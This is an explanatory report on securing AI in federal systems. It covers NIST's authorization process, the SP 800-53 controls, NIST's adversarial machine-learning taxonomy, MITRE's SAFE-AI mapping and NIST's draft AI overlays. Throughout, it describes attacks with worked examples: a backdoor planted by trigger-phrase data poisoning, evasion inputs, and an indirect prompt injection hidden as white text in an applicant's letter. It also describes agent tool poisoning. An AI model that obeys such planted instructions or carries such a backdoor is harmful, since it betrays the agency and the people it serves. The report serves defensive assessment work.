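# Security Controls for AI in Federal Systems: NIST Overlays and the Authorization Decision

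## How federal systems are authorized and how machine-learning systems are attacked

A US federal agency may run an information system only after a senior official, called the authorizing official, has accepted its security risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). The official rarely examines the system personally and relies instead on evidence about its controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) defines a control as a countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, or that manages privacy risks. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) assigns it to write security standards for federal systems.

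Most of the controls come from a single catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. The catalog is intended for every type of computing platform. Its examples range from general-purpose computers and cloud systems to industrial control systems and Internet of Things devices, but do not include machine-learning models. Agencies now run such models inside the same systems, and an attacker can subvert a model by manipulating its training data or inputs, without touching the software around it. How well controls for ordinary software protect against such attacks is an open question.

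### The seven steps, applied to one system

Federal agencies authorize systems through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST sets out in SP 800-37. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Older descriptions, such as an overview by the Energy Department laboratory PNNL, list six because they follow a revision from before NIST added the prepare step.

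To illustrate the steps, suppose a federal office issues permits to small businesses. Applicants fill in a web form and attach supporting documents. A classifier trained on ten years of past decisions flags applications that look fraudulent, and a language model writes a short summary of each attachment for the clerk who decides.

In the preparatory step the office names the people who will carry out the framework and settles how much risk it is willing to tolerate. It then categorizes the system under FIPS 199, a federal standard of 2004. For confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, the office judges how much harm a loss would do: low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, high a severe or catastrophic one. In the notation of the standard the permit system might come out as

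SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

because leaked tax records or wrong decisions would do serious harm, while a day offline would be a nuisance. A companion standard, FIPS 200, takes the highest of the three values as the rating of the whole system, so this one is moderate. Note that the rating measures harm and nothing else. It would be the same if the office replaced its classifier with a clerk's checklist, provided that the records and the consequences of error stayed the same. The presence of a model therefore makes no difference, in itself, at the step that fixes how much protection the system gets.

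Because the system is rated moderate, the office starts with the moderate baseline in SP 800-53B, a predefined set of controls. It tailors that set by dropping controls for equipment it does not have, such as wireless access points, adding others where it sees a particular danger, and recording its reasons. It also inherits some controls from other organizations. For example, if the system is housed in a departmental data center, the center is responsible for the guards and locks. NIST says one purpose of the framework is to establish who is accountable for inherited controls and for the office's own. The office then implements the selected controls and documents how it did so.

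The assessor then has to establish whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results. This is fairly mechanical for an access list, because the assessor can compare the accounts with the staff roster. It is much less clear what result a security control for a classifier should produce. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the research nonprofit MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors who use criteria from conventional IT may overlook threats specific to AI, because AI systems often behave in non-deterministic ways that conventional systems do not.

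The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and may then authorize the system, authorize it with conditions or refuse. Some risk always remains, and the official accepts it by signing the authorization. Kressel and colleagues define this residual risk as what remains after security measures are in place, which an organization has to accept, transfer, ignore or manage by other means such as insurance or contingency planning.

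Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. A change to ordinary software usually means new code or a new configuration, and either one appears in the change records. The permit office's classifier can also change when someone retrains it on last month's applications, even if the code stays the same. Whether retraining calls for another assessment is a matter of judgment, and an office that thinks of change as new code could easily miss that retraining is a change at all.

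All of this describes civilian systems. NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems (those used for intelligence, military or classified work) unless the officials in charge of such systems expressly approve. Agencies select controls for these systems under a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253.

### How a control is built

NIST groups the catalog's controls into twenty families, including Access Control (AC), System and Information Integrity (SI) and Supply Chain Risk Management (SR). AC-6, on least privilege, is a good example because it is short and matters a great deal for language models that can open files or send messages.

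Every control begins with its statement, which is the binding part. *Least Privilege*, a page on the public reference site STIG Viewer, gives the AC-6 statement as a single sentence requiring an agency to allow only the access that "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" need for their assigned tasks. A language model that fetches a file for a clerk is plausibly a process acting on behalf of a user, and so covered by AC-6, although a quick reader could miss this.

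A discussion follows the statement and explains the control without adding obligations. The discussion for AC-6 extends the principle to system processes, which should run with no more privilege than necessary, and says that organizations may need to create extra processes, roles and accounts to achieve this.

Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. The statement of AC-6 has none, but its enhancements do. Enhancements are optional ways to strengthen a control, and are numbered in brackets. AC-6(2) requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work. According to STIG Viewer's *Non-privileged Access for Nonsecurity Functions*, this limits exposure while someone operates from within a privileged account. NIST lets each organization specify the security functions. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part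 of the rules of the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, fills the blank with "all security functions". An agency outside that program could specify a narrower set, so a FedRAMP cloud service and that agency's system could both truthfully be reported as satisfying AC-6(2) while meeting different requirements.

### Catalog, baseline and overlay

"The 800-53 controls" can refer to different things, including the catalog and a baseline. The catalog is the full set of controls and enhancements. No system has to implement all of it, and a control may be listed without any system using it. A baseline is a selection from the catalog for systems with a given impact rating. Some of the confusion arises because SP 800-53 also contained the baselines until NIST moved them to SP 800-53B with the fifth revision.

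AC-6 shows why the difference matters. The control is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so an office with a low-impact system does not have to adopt it. AC-6(8), an enhancement that keeps designated software from running with higher privileges than the user who started it, is in the catalog but in none of NIST's three security baselines. An agency can still add it through tailoring. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) did so at the department level when it revised its access-control standard, also adding AC-6(6), on privileged access by outsiders, and a number of other controls.

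An overlay tailors security controls once for a kind of system or threat so that many organizations can reuse the result. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, from its project on overlays for AI, says that an overlay's author can select controls from the catalog, modify them to address unusual risks, add guidance for implementers, and set the parameter values that the catalog leaves blank. One long-standing federal overlay covers High Value Assets, systems whose loss would do exceptional damage, and the U.S. Department of Education wrote its standard so that parameter values from that overlay could replace its own. An overlay does not apply to a particular system until the agency adopts it or someone with authority over the agency requires it.

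The catalog changes slowly. In Release 5.2.0, issued on 27 August 2025, NIST added one control and two enhancements, which deal with resilient design, log formats and the root causes of software flaws. None is specific to machine learning.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The overlay project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), lists only one NIST publication as directly related to its work. That publication is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which specialists usually cite by its number, AI 100-2 E2025. It is a taxonomy of attacks, issued as voluntary guidance, and contains no controls. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and networks to older taxonomies. By design, it does not address how an organization should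 decide about using an AI system given these attacks and the weakness of the defenses. The taxonomy therefore complements the Risk Management Framework, which ends in such a decision but has no list of attacks on models.

The main division is between predictive and generative AI. Predictive systems, such as the permit office's fraud classifier, assign labels or estimate values. Generative systems, such as the office's summarizer, produce content like text or images. Several attacks apply to both.

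Within each half, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown denies other users timely access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly, in line with the attacker's aims. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which may be training data or the model's own parameters; they note that traditional cybersecurity would call this confidentiality. These three goals match the three properties that FIPS 199 rates. For generative AI they add a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. Misuse has no obvious place in a FIPS 199 rating. If a user coaxes the permit office's summarizer into writing instructions for a crime, the office's records may still stay secret, correct and available.

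Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit queries, which makes these attacks the most practical. Gray-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker may know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also accounts for the system's defenses, are classified as white-box attacks.

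The taxonomy treats an attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge. For predictive systems, it lists six "capabilities". Five are forms of access: control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, and query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker cannot change the labels on the training examples. For generative systems, the taxonomy lists four capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, query access and resource control. Only resource control is new, and it means the ability to alter a document or web page that the model will later read.

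Each kind of attack has an identifier that begins with NISTAML. The table gives those for the attacks that matter most for federal controls.

| Attack | Identifier | When it happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013; backdoor .023, targeted .024 | Training | Control of some training data |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026; through suppliers .051 | Training or supply | Control of the model's parameters |
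| Evasion | .022; black-box .025 | Use | Control of an input, or queries |
| Prompt injection by the user | .018 | Use | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | .015 | Use | Control of something the model reads |
| Model extraction | .031 | Use | Queries |
| Training-data extraction | .038 | Use | Queries |
| Model inversion | None of its own; part of reconstruction, .032 | Use | Queries |
| Membership inference | .033 | Use | Queries |

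Tying controls to these identifiers requires some care. The same number can appear under several goals, and .018 appears under all four. The generative half of the index omits model extraction, though the text describes it for generative models. The text also uses two identifiers for availability attacks, .016 and .017, that the index lacks. Since June 2025, NIST's publication record for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice that the first page of the index contains an error, which a later revision is to correct.

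### The attacks one by one

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. In the permit office, a fraud ring could file hundreds of harmless applications that all contain one unusual phrase, so that a classifier trained on them treats the phrase as a sign of honesty. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack clean-label, because the clerks supply the labels and the ring never changes them. It is also a backdoor attack, because the classifier works normally until the phrase, called the trigger, appears. Other poisoning attacks change the prediction for only a few chosen cases (targeted poisoning) or degrade the model for everybody (availability poisoning). In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, for example when a supplier ships a tampered model.

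In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. The attacker starts with an input x that the model f classifies correctly and looks for a small change r such that f(x + r) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. In one early formulation, the attacker searches for the shortest such r, so that a person looking at the altered image notices nothing wrong. A standard example is a road sign that a vision system fails to recognize after someone adds a few black and white stickers. Most real attackers use less mathematical methods. In a study described in the taxonomy, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image. Attackers who do optimize can use recent techniques that typically need fewer than a thousand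 queries and no inside knowledge of the model.

Prompt injection is specific to generative models. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so it can treat text that should be data as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a resource that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, an applicant to the permit office could put white text on a white page telling the summarizer to describe the permit application as complete. A jailbreak is an attack by the user to get around restrictions on what the model may say, so an injection that steals a file is not a jailbreak.

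The remaining four attacks all breach secrecy. Their names are easy to mix up, so it helps to distinguish them by what the attacker obtains.

Model extraction yields information about a model's architecture or parameters. An attacker might send the permit office thousands of made-up applications and use the verdicts to build a substitute classifier on which to test fraudulent applications. According to research that the taxonomy cites, exact extraction is impossible, and even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in the general case. But partial extraction can be useful and has worked on commercial language models, from which researchers recovered the hidden dimension (the width of the model's internal representation) and one layer of parameters. Such knowledge moves an attacker from the black-box setting toward the white-box one, where other attacks become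 stronger.

Training-data extraction recovers pieces of the data a generative model was trained on. For example, a user types the opening of a letter, and the model completes it with the telephone number of a real person whose correspondence was in the training set. The attack tends to succeed more often when the attacker already knows something about the text, and larger models appear more prone to it. The official identifier, .038, has the broader title "data extraction" and also covers material that was never used for training but is in the model's context, such as rows from a database. These are different problems for an agency, because it can disconnect a database in an afternoon, while data the model has memorized stays in the model.

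In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a representative example of a class on which the model was trained, rather than recovering an actual record. An attacker who queries a face-recognition gate, for example, might produce a synthetic picture that resembles the employee behind a given label. Vassilev and colleagues stress that such images are similar in meaning to the training images but do not reproduce them. They discuss the attack briefly, as a type of data reconstruction.

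Membership inference gives the attacker one bit of information, whether a particular record was in the training set. That can be damaging enough. If a model learned from the files of patients with a rare disease, then to show that a person's file was among them is to disclose the diagnosis. The simplest version uses the fact that training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the examples it has seen. The attacker computes the loss on a record x with label y and declares it a member if

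loss(f(x), y) < τ

with the threshold τ set at the average loss on the training examples. More elaborate attacks train "shadow" models, imitations whose training data the attacker knows, and learn from them what membership looks like.

Here one defense, differential privacy, does offer a mathematical guarantee. It adds calibrated noise to a computation, such as the training of a model, so that no single record can influence the result by more than a certain amount. A parameter ε sets that amount. In the basic definition, one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times more likely. Small values give strong privacy but reduce accuracy, and organizations often choose large ones. The Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, and e^19.61 is more than 300 million. The actual leakage may be far below this worst-case bound, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by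 experiment as well. A control that required differential privacy but left ε blank would have the same problem as AC-6(2), but to a worse degree, because an agency could comply by choosing a value that guarantees almost nothing.

### Why a baseline may miss an attack

One of these attacks might succeed even after the permit office has implemented its whole moderate baseline and the assessor has found no deficiencies. There are four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

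There may be no control that covers the attack. If the office bought a classifier with a backdoor from a supplier, and nothing in the catalog called for a test that would have found it, NIST has to write a new control. But it is hard to prove that a control is missing, because many existing controls are very broad. SA-11, for example, covers testing by developers, and a determined reader could argue that this includes searching for backdoors.

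A control can also exist but lie outside the baseline. Suppose the summarizer runs under an account that can open every file in the office, while the clerk who uses it can open only a few. AC-6(8) addresses software that has more privilege than its user, but the office never considered it because the moderate baseline does not include it. In principle, the office can easily add the enhancement by tailoring, or an overlay can add it for every office with a similar system.

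The baseline may also contain the right control without mentioning models. AC-6 is in the moderate baseline, and its phrase about processes acting on behalf of users fits the summarizer well enough. But an assessor who reads it with human accounts in mind will check only the clerks' permissions and not the summarizer's. If assessors read it, a few lines of guidance would fix this without a new control.

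The last possibility is that no known safeguard works reliably. Evasion and prompt injection are the obvious candidates, since NIST acknowledges that the available defenses against them are partial. Even if the baseline includes the right control, the control is clearly worded, and the assessor is diligent, the summarizer will still sometimes follow the hidden instruction in the applicant's letter. Adding more controls of the same kind would lengthen the security plan without changing that. The office can limit the damage, for instance by denying the summarizer access to confidential information, but the authorizing official must accept the remaining risk or keep the system switched off.

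The explanations can overlap, and people disagree about which one fits a given attack. The disagreement matters because an overlay can fix a bad selection of controls or unclear wording, but it cannot supply a defense that nobody has invented. Assessors therefore need to determine which of these failures allowed each attack on a federal system.

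## MITRE's mapping of AI attacks onto the existing controls

When MITRE published *SAFE-AI* in April 2025, NIST had issued no guidance on choosing controls for AI systems. Kressel and colleagues listed threats to AI systems, matched each one to existing controls in SP 800-53 instead of writing new ones, and described the risk that would remain once an agency had those controls in place. The result is a first answer to whether the existing catalog covers attacks on models, but it is not an official government position. Parts of it seem to come from work on a tax-processing system. One row of the threat table concerns Google's DocumentAI, a service that reads scanned documents, and another mentions forms that go through without an "IRS gatekeeper".

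### From an attack to a set of controls

The threats come largely from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public knowledge base that MITRE maintains. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and is based on observed attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique, whereas NIST's taxonomy sorts them by the attacker's goal. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at a given stage, such as getting information out of the system. A technique is a way of doing it, such as sending queries to the model and collecting the answers. The version Kressel and colleagues used had 14 tactics and 52 techniques. They mark 12 of the techniques, including phishing, as common to ATLAS and ATT&CK.

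Two ATLAS tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a security training firm, one concerns the attacker's level of access to the model, and the other concerns preparation, such as training a substitute model offline to develop an evasion attack. The preparation matters for any mapping to controls because a fraud ring can do much of it on its own computers, where the permit office's security plan cannot stop it.

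Kressel and colleagues divide every AI-enabled system into four elements. The environment is the infrastructure, including the network, computing and storage. The AI platform is the software around the model, including the application and the operating system. The AI model turns inputs into outputs, and the AI data are what the agency uses to train and tune it. In the permit office, these would be the data center; the web form and its supporting software; the classifier and the language model; and the ten years of past decisions. The four elements are supposed to cover the whole system, so an agency must address each risk in at least one of them. But the definition of AI data covers only training and tuning, so an applicant's attached letter, which the summarizer reads once, has no clear place in the scheme. The threat table covers hidden instructions in such letters under the platform.

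The table has 40 rows, one for each threat. Each row describes the concern, lists the relevant controls under each of the four elements, states the residual risk and names a related technique. The same control often appears under several elements because each requires different evidence. For AC-6 (least privilege), for example, someone assessing the data would ask who can alter the training set, while someone assessing the platform would also ask which files the model's plugins can open.

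Kressel and colleagues add to the prepare, select and assess steps of the Risk Management Framework and consider the other four largely unaffected. To prepare, an agency should bring in AI specialists, reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate, and check that the controls its systems share also suit AI. If it buys a model as a service, it must work out which part of each control the supplier provides and which part remains its own responsibility. They also add a rule that a model which changes after exposure to sensitive data must itself be treated as sensitive. They leave fairness and reliability out of scope.

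Leaving the monitoring step unchanged seems inconsistent with the threat table, which repeatedly recommends continual testing because models and data drift. Monitoring is also the step in which someone would have to notice the effects of retraining.

### The hundred controls

Kressel and colleagues use the threat table to compile a list of 100 controls, 11 of them enhancements, that an AI-enabled system's security plan should include. System and Communications Protection (SC) has the most, with 18, followed by Access Control (AC) with 17. System and Services Acquisition (SA), System and Information Integrity (SI) and Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) have nine each, so these five families account for 62 of the 100. Configuration management and identification have seven each, auditing has five, and program management has four. Assessment, maintenance and planning have three each, contingency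 planning and risk assessment have two each, and training and physical protection have one each.

The mapping includes no controls from four of the twenty families: incident response, media protection, personnel security, and processing of personal information. Incident response is an odd omission, since the row on backdoors includes an instruction for agencies to share information about errors and attack patterns with incident databases.

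Some individual omissions are also surprising. The list leaves out SA-11, on developer testing, although a search for backdoors would naturally fall under that control. It also omits CA-7, on continuous monitoring, and AC-6(8), on software with more privilege than its user. An agency would still have SA-11 and CA-7 from its moderate baseline, but its assessors would get no AI-specific questions to go with them.

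The list also shows which baselines each control belongs to. MITRE counts 52 of the 100 controls in the low baseline and 78 in the moderate one. Seven more appear only in the high baseline, and 15 are in none. The permit office would therefore start with 78 and have to add the other 22 by tailoring. If the mapping is sound, most of the work is applying familiar controls to models, and a smaller part is selecting controls that the baseline leaves out.

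### Three threats and what remains of them

The listed controls achieve much more in some rows than in others. The table below shows three of the rows, using MITRE's assignments to the moderate baseline.

| Threat | Controls listed | Of these, in the moderate baseline | Residual risk according to Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply attack | PE-11 | PE-11 | Little, given proper planning |
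| Cost harvesting | AU-6(5), SC-5, SC-6 | SC-5 | Some extra cost or loss of service quality |
| Evasion | AC-2(12), AC-4(15), SI-10 | SI-10 | Carefully crafted inputs remain difficult to prevent |

Training a large model takes a great deal of time and computing, and a power failure can interrupt it. Developers guard against this by saving the model's state at intervals, though this takes a lot of storage and bandwidth for a very large model. The listed control is PE-11, on emergency power. A generator works the same way whether the computers are training a neural network or running payroll, and the agency can test it by switching off the mains. The threat is barely an attack on machine learning, and this is the only one of the 40 rows in which Kressel and colleagues call the residual risk little.

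Cost harvesting means running up the bill for a model, either by flooding it with useless queries or by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. These slow inputs include "sponge" examples, which activate as many parts of a neural network as possible. SC-5, on denial of service, works well against flooding because an agency can limit the number of queries from each user. It is weaker against sponge examples because each slow query still counts as only one. A quota on computing time would help, and SC-6, on allocating resources, is the obvious basis for one. But SC-6 is in no baseline, and AU-6(5), which combines audit records from different sources to reveal unusual activity, is only in the high baseline.

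A separate row on denial of service describes nearly the same attack and cites the same ATLAS technique, but for the platform it lists two supply-chain controls that have no obvious connection to flooding. The mapping is evidently uneven, and an agency should not assume that each cell was carefully chosen.

Controls for evasion also exist, but they probably do little. AC-2(12) calls for monitoring accounts for atypical use. It might catch an applicant who submits dozens of slightly different applications to find one that the classifier passes, but not one who prepares on a substitute model and submits a single application. AC-4(15) detects information that should not cross from one security domain to another, but an evasive application contains no such information. SI-10 calls for input validation, which in ordinary software means checking that an entry has the right format, length and range.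 An attacker who changes x to x + r will choose r so that the result is still a valid application, which passes every such check even though the classifier misjudges it.

Kressel and colleagues suggest that a person review cases or make spot checks to counter a similar threat, the manipulation of document contents. In the permit office, a clerk would look at some of the applications the classifier has cleared. This seems more promising than any of the three controls in the evasion row because it does not depend on recognizing the attack in the input.

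### The assessors' questions

Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions for the assessment, sorted by control and system element, with expected answers. Most of the answers repeat the question as a statement and leave a blank for the agency to fill in, so their value depends on what an assessor accepts in the blank.

AC-6 covers least privilege, which is well understood and means much the same for a plugin as for a person. The assessor asks "What permissions are granted to plugins" and how the agency prevents excessive privilege. The expected answer lists each plugin's permissions and explains how a new plugin gets its own. A good answer from the permit office would show that the summarizer's plugin can read the current attachment but cannot open other applicants' files or send anything out. The assessor can check this in a few minutes by trying to make the plugin open another file.

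"How is the AI platform robustness evaluated against adversarial attacks?" is a harder question, but the expected answer is only that the agency evaluates its models regularly by some method. An office could satisfy the form by writing "quarterly testing." A useful answer would name the attacks tried, including adaptive ones, and give the number of attempts, the success rate and the model version. Without the success rate, the authorizing official learns that someone tested the model but not how well it withstood the attacks.

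This question appears under SI-3, on malicious code, and a related question about adversarial training appears under SI-7, on integrity. The evasion row cites neither control, so an assessor who follows that row will reach SI-10 and ask about prompt filters, but will miss the two questions that concern evasion most directly.

A few of the expected answers are substantive. For example, when asked "How is poisoned data detected for the AI Model?", the agency should reply that it has built a test set with answers supplied by people, compares the model's results with them, traces the cause and extent of any deviation, and alerts the security office. A good answer would also show that the test set did not come from the same records as the training data. Even then, the test would miss the fraud ring's backdoor unless the test set happened to contain the trigger phrase.

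Other questions have little to do with their controls. CM-14 allows only digitally signed components to be installed, but the assessor asks how the agency installs patches and never mentions signatures. AC-7 limits unsuccessful logon attempts, but one of its questions is how many sessions a user can have open at once. An assessor who used the list as written could finish the interview without learning whether the agency had implemented either control.

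### A mapped control and an effective one

Kressel and colleagues reuse familiar controls for a practical reason. Because the threats and safeguards are described in terms assessors already know, only the affected parts of an assessment plan need to change, and teams can work much as before. This is a considerable advantage because agencies have staff, contracts and record-keeping built around SP 800-53, and a separate scheme for AI would have to compete with all of it. The existing controls also address much of the problem in access, configuration and supply chains, including the theft of model files.

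The objection is that a control's title can fit an attack even though the safeguard agencies normally implement under that title does nothing to stop it. This worry is most serious for SI-10, input validation, because it appears in nine of the 40 rows, including those on evasion and on both kinds of prompt injection. Input validation has an excellent record where a program can keep commands separate from data, and Kressel and colleagues sensibly recommend strict parameterized inputs for plugins, which maintain that separation. But a language model receives both commands and data as text. An office can still filter the text for suspicious phrases and report SI-10 as implemented, but the filter relies on guessing the attacker's wording and doesn't provide the structural barrier that parameterized inputs do.

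Direct prompt injection is a similar case. The table lists AC-3 (access enforcement), and the assessor is to ask how the agency approves access to the chat. Approval keeps out unapproved users, but it does not restrain the attacker in a direct injection, who is an approved user.

The row on indirect prompt injection shows most clearly why a mapping cannot establish that controls work. It lists six controls, all of which are in the moderate baseline according to MITRE's own column. The permit office could implement all six and pass its assessment without any tailoring. Yet Kressel and colleagues write of the same row that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be", because injected prompts can come from any uncontrolled source and the model's reasoning cannot be inspected as ordinary program logic can. The mapping shows that relevant controls exist, and the baseline column helps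 indicate whether a system has them, but only a test can establish whether they work against the attack.

To their credit, Kressel and colleagues acknowledge this in a residual-risk column beside the controls. Its entries are often blunter than the controls would suggest, but they include no probabilities or measured success rates, so an authorizing official can learn from them that risk remains but not how much.

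### What ATLAS has added since

*SAFE-AI* maps one version of ATLAS, which has since grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. In a release dated 27 May 2026, MITRE (2026) listed 101 techniques under 16 tactics, nearly twice the 52 techniques in the version that Kressel and colleagues mapped. MITRE has also begun to mark the maturity of each technique, so users can distinguish attacks that have worked only in research settings from those with stronger evidence. This would help an agency decide which new entries to address first.

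Many of the additions concern agents, AI systems that carry out actions with reduced human oversight. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes an attacker who tampers with a harmless tool that an agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output, to gain lasting influence over what the agent does. In a related technique, *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, the victim triggers the attack by using the tool. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* explains how an attacker can make an agent delete files with a tool that can change data.

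None of these is among the techniques in *SAFE-AI*, though some of its rows come close. For excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or autonomy than its task requires, *SAFE-AI* recommends AC-6, CM-7 (on disabling unneeded functions) and human approval of all actions. These measures would help considerably against file deletion, since an agent without permission to delete files cannot be tricked into deleting them. They would help less against a poisoned tool that the agent needs and has permission to use. MITRE's own account of the defenses is incomplete. All three descriptions come from D3FEND, its catalog of defensive techniques, but the entries do not yet include artifacts, which are the files, processes and other objects that the catalog uses to connect an attack with its countermeasures.

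The most useful addition for an assessor may be a way to run attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE and its partners have begun writing playbooks for emulating threats to AI systems. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, with code that lets the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code publicly. With such a playbook, an assessor could attack the permit office's summarizer while all six listed controls are running and count how often the attack succeeds.

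## NIST's control overlays for AI systems

Four months after MITRE published *SAFE-AI*, NIST started official work on the same problem. In a concept paper of 14 August, NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays, each adapting the SP 800-53 controls to one kind of AI system. It named the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment and talk to the NIST staff running it.

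The project has five use cases. One covers organizations that adapt a large language model as an assistant, one covers predictive AI, two cover agents (one for single agents and one for groups), and one is for AI developers. NIST intends organizations with several types of AI to use the overlays together. The permit office would need two, because its fraud classifier is predictive and its summarizer is generative. NIST justifies the project with much the same practical argument MITRE makes, that AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure and many organizations already have procedures for implementing and assessing SP 800-53 controls.

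### The drafts and their dates

The most detailed document so far is an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released on 8 January, six days before a public workshop. It contains eleven controls worked out as examples, a list of others under consideration, and placeholders for most of the remaining text. NIST plans to publish the series as five reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, 8605A will cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C developers, and 8605D both kinds of agent systems.

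The first drafts are late. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. In the outline, NIST scheduled IR 8605 and 8605A for the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group developing the overlays, told a conference that the predictive draft would arrive in the summer and the agent draft in late summer or early fall. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), she said NIST would issue the drafts one after another and revise them as it learned, because "adoption is happening now."

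As of 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft of any overlay, and the outline was still the latest text there. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. That now looks ambitious, since every volume still needs at least one round of public comment. In the meantime, an agency authorizing an AI system can borrow ideas from the outline, but no one is required to follow it.

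An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI." The order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 20 October NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Only the vocabulary changed. For example, the use case "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive AI" became "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI," but it still concerns systems such as résumé screeners. NIST did not alter its earlier publications, so anyone searching for its work on the subject now has to try both terms.

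### How NIST derives an overlay

NIST assumes that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software," according to its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). It matches the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53, then identifies which of those controls are in the moderate baseline. It assumes that the organization has already implemented those in the baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case by filling in parameters, rewording requirements or adding to the discussion.

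For example, one of the controls NIST matches to model extraction (NISTAML.031) is SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information. SC-7(10) is not in the moderate baseline, so an organization that adopts the overlay takes on a new requirement. NIST also adds discussion of how information can leak from a model.

In the workshop slides, the method also includes a risk assessment before controls are chosen and, at the end, a comparison of the chosen controls with those the organization already has. For predictive AI, NIST describes the risk assessment as "notional" and has not yet determined the comparison. A hypothetical assessment is probably unavoidable in a document meant for many agencies, but it gives no evidence of how likely an attack is on any actual system.

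Each entry in the overlay will show whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which phases of the model's life it applies to, what NIST assumes, how NIST has tailored the control, and which attacks it concerns. The format has no field for residual risk, which Kressel and colleagues described in every row of *SAFE-AI*. An authorizing official could therefore learn from an entry that a control is relevant to evasion, but not whether evasion would still be easy with the control in place.

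### Four controls as drafted

NIST's draft for AC-6 adds discussion clarifying that least privilege applies to services, models, training pipelines and AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests that organizations consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the trained model and the monitoring software, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

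In the permit office, the retraining job could then read past decisions but not alter them, and it could write a new model file. The service that classifies applications could read the model file but not replace it. An intruder who took over that service could not poison the data or the model, the two attacks NIST cites for AC-6. The fraud ring described earlier could still poison the training data, because it does so by submitting applications, which requires only the privileges every applicant has.

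RA-5 requires an organization to scan for vulnerabilities but leaves a blank for how often. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals based on risk. Scanning after model changes would help because retraining can change a classifier without changing its code. But NIST does not define "significant," so the permit office could decide that its monthly retraining doesn't qualify. The organization must also still choose the interval for regular scans, so NIST's proposal only partly fills in the blank.

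A conventional scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws, so it can detect an outdated machine-learning library. It has little chance of detecting targeted poisoning or model poisoning, which NIST also cites for RA-5, because a poisoned model can use the same file format and libraries as a clean one. NIST asks organizations to consider how to adapt their tools to model files and other unusual components, but doesn't name a tool that can scan them.

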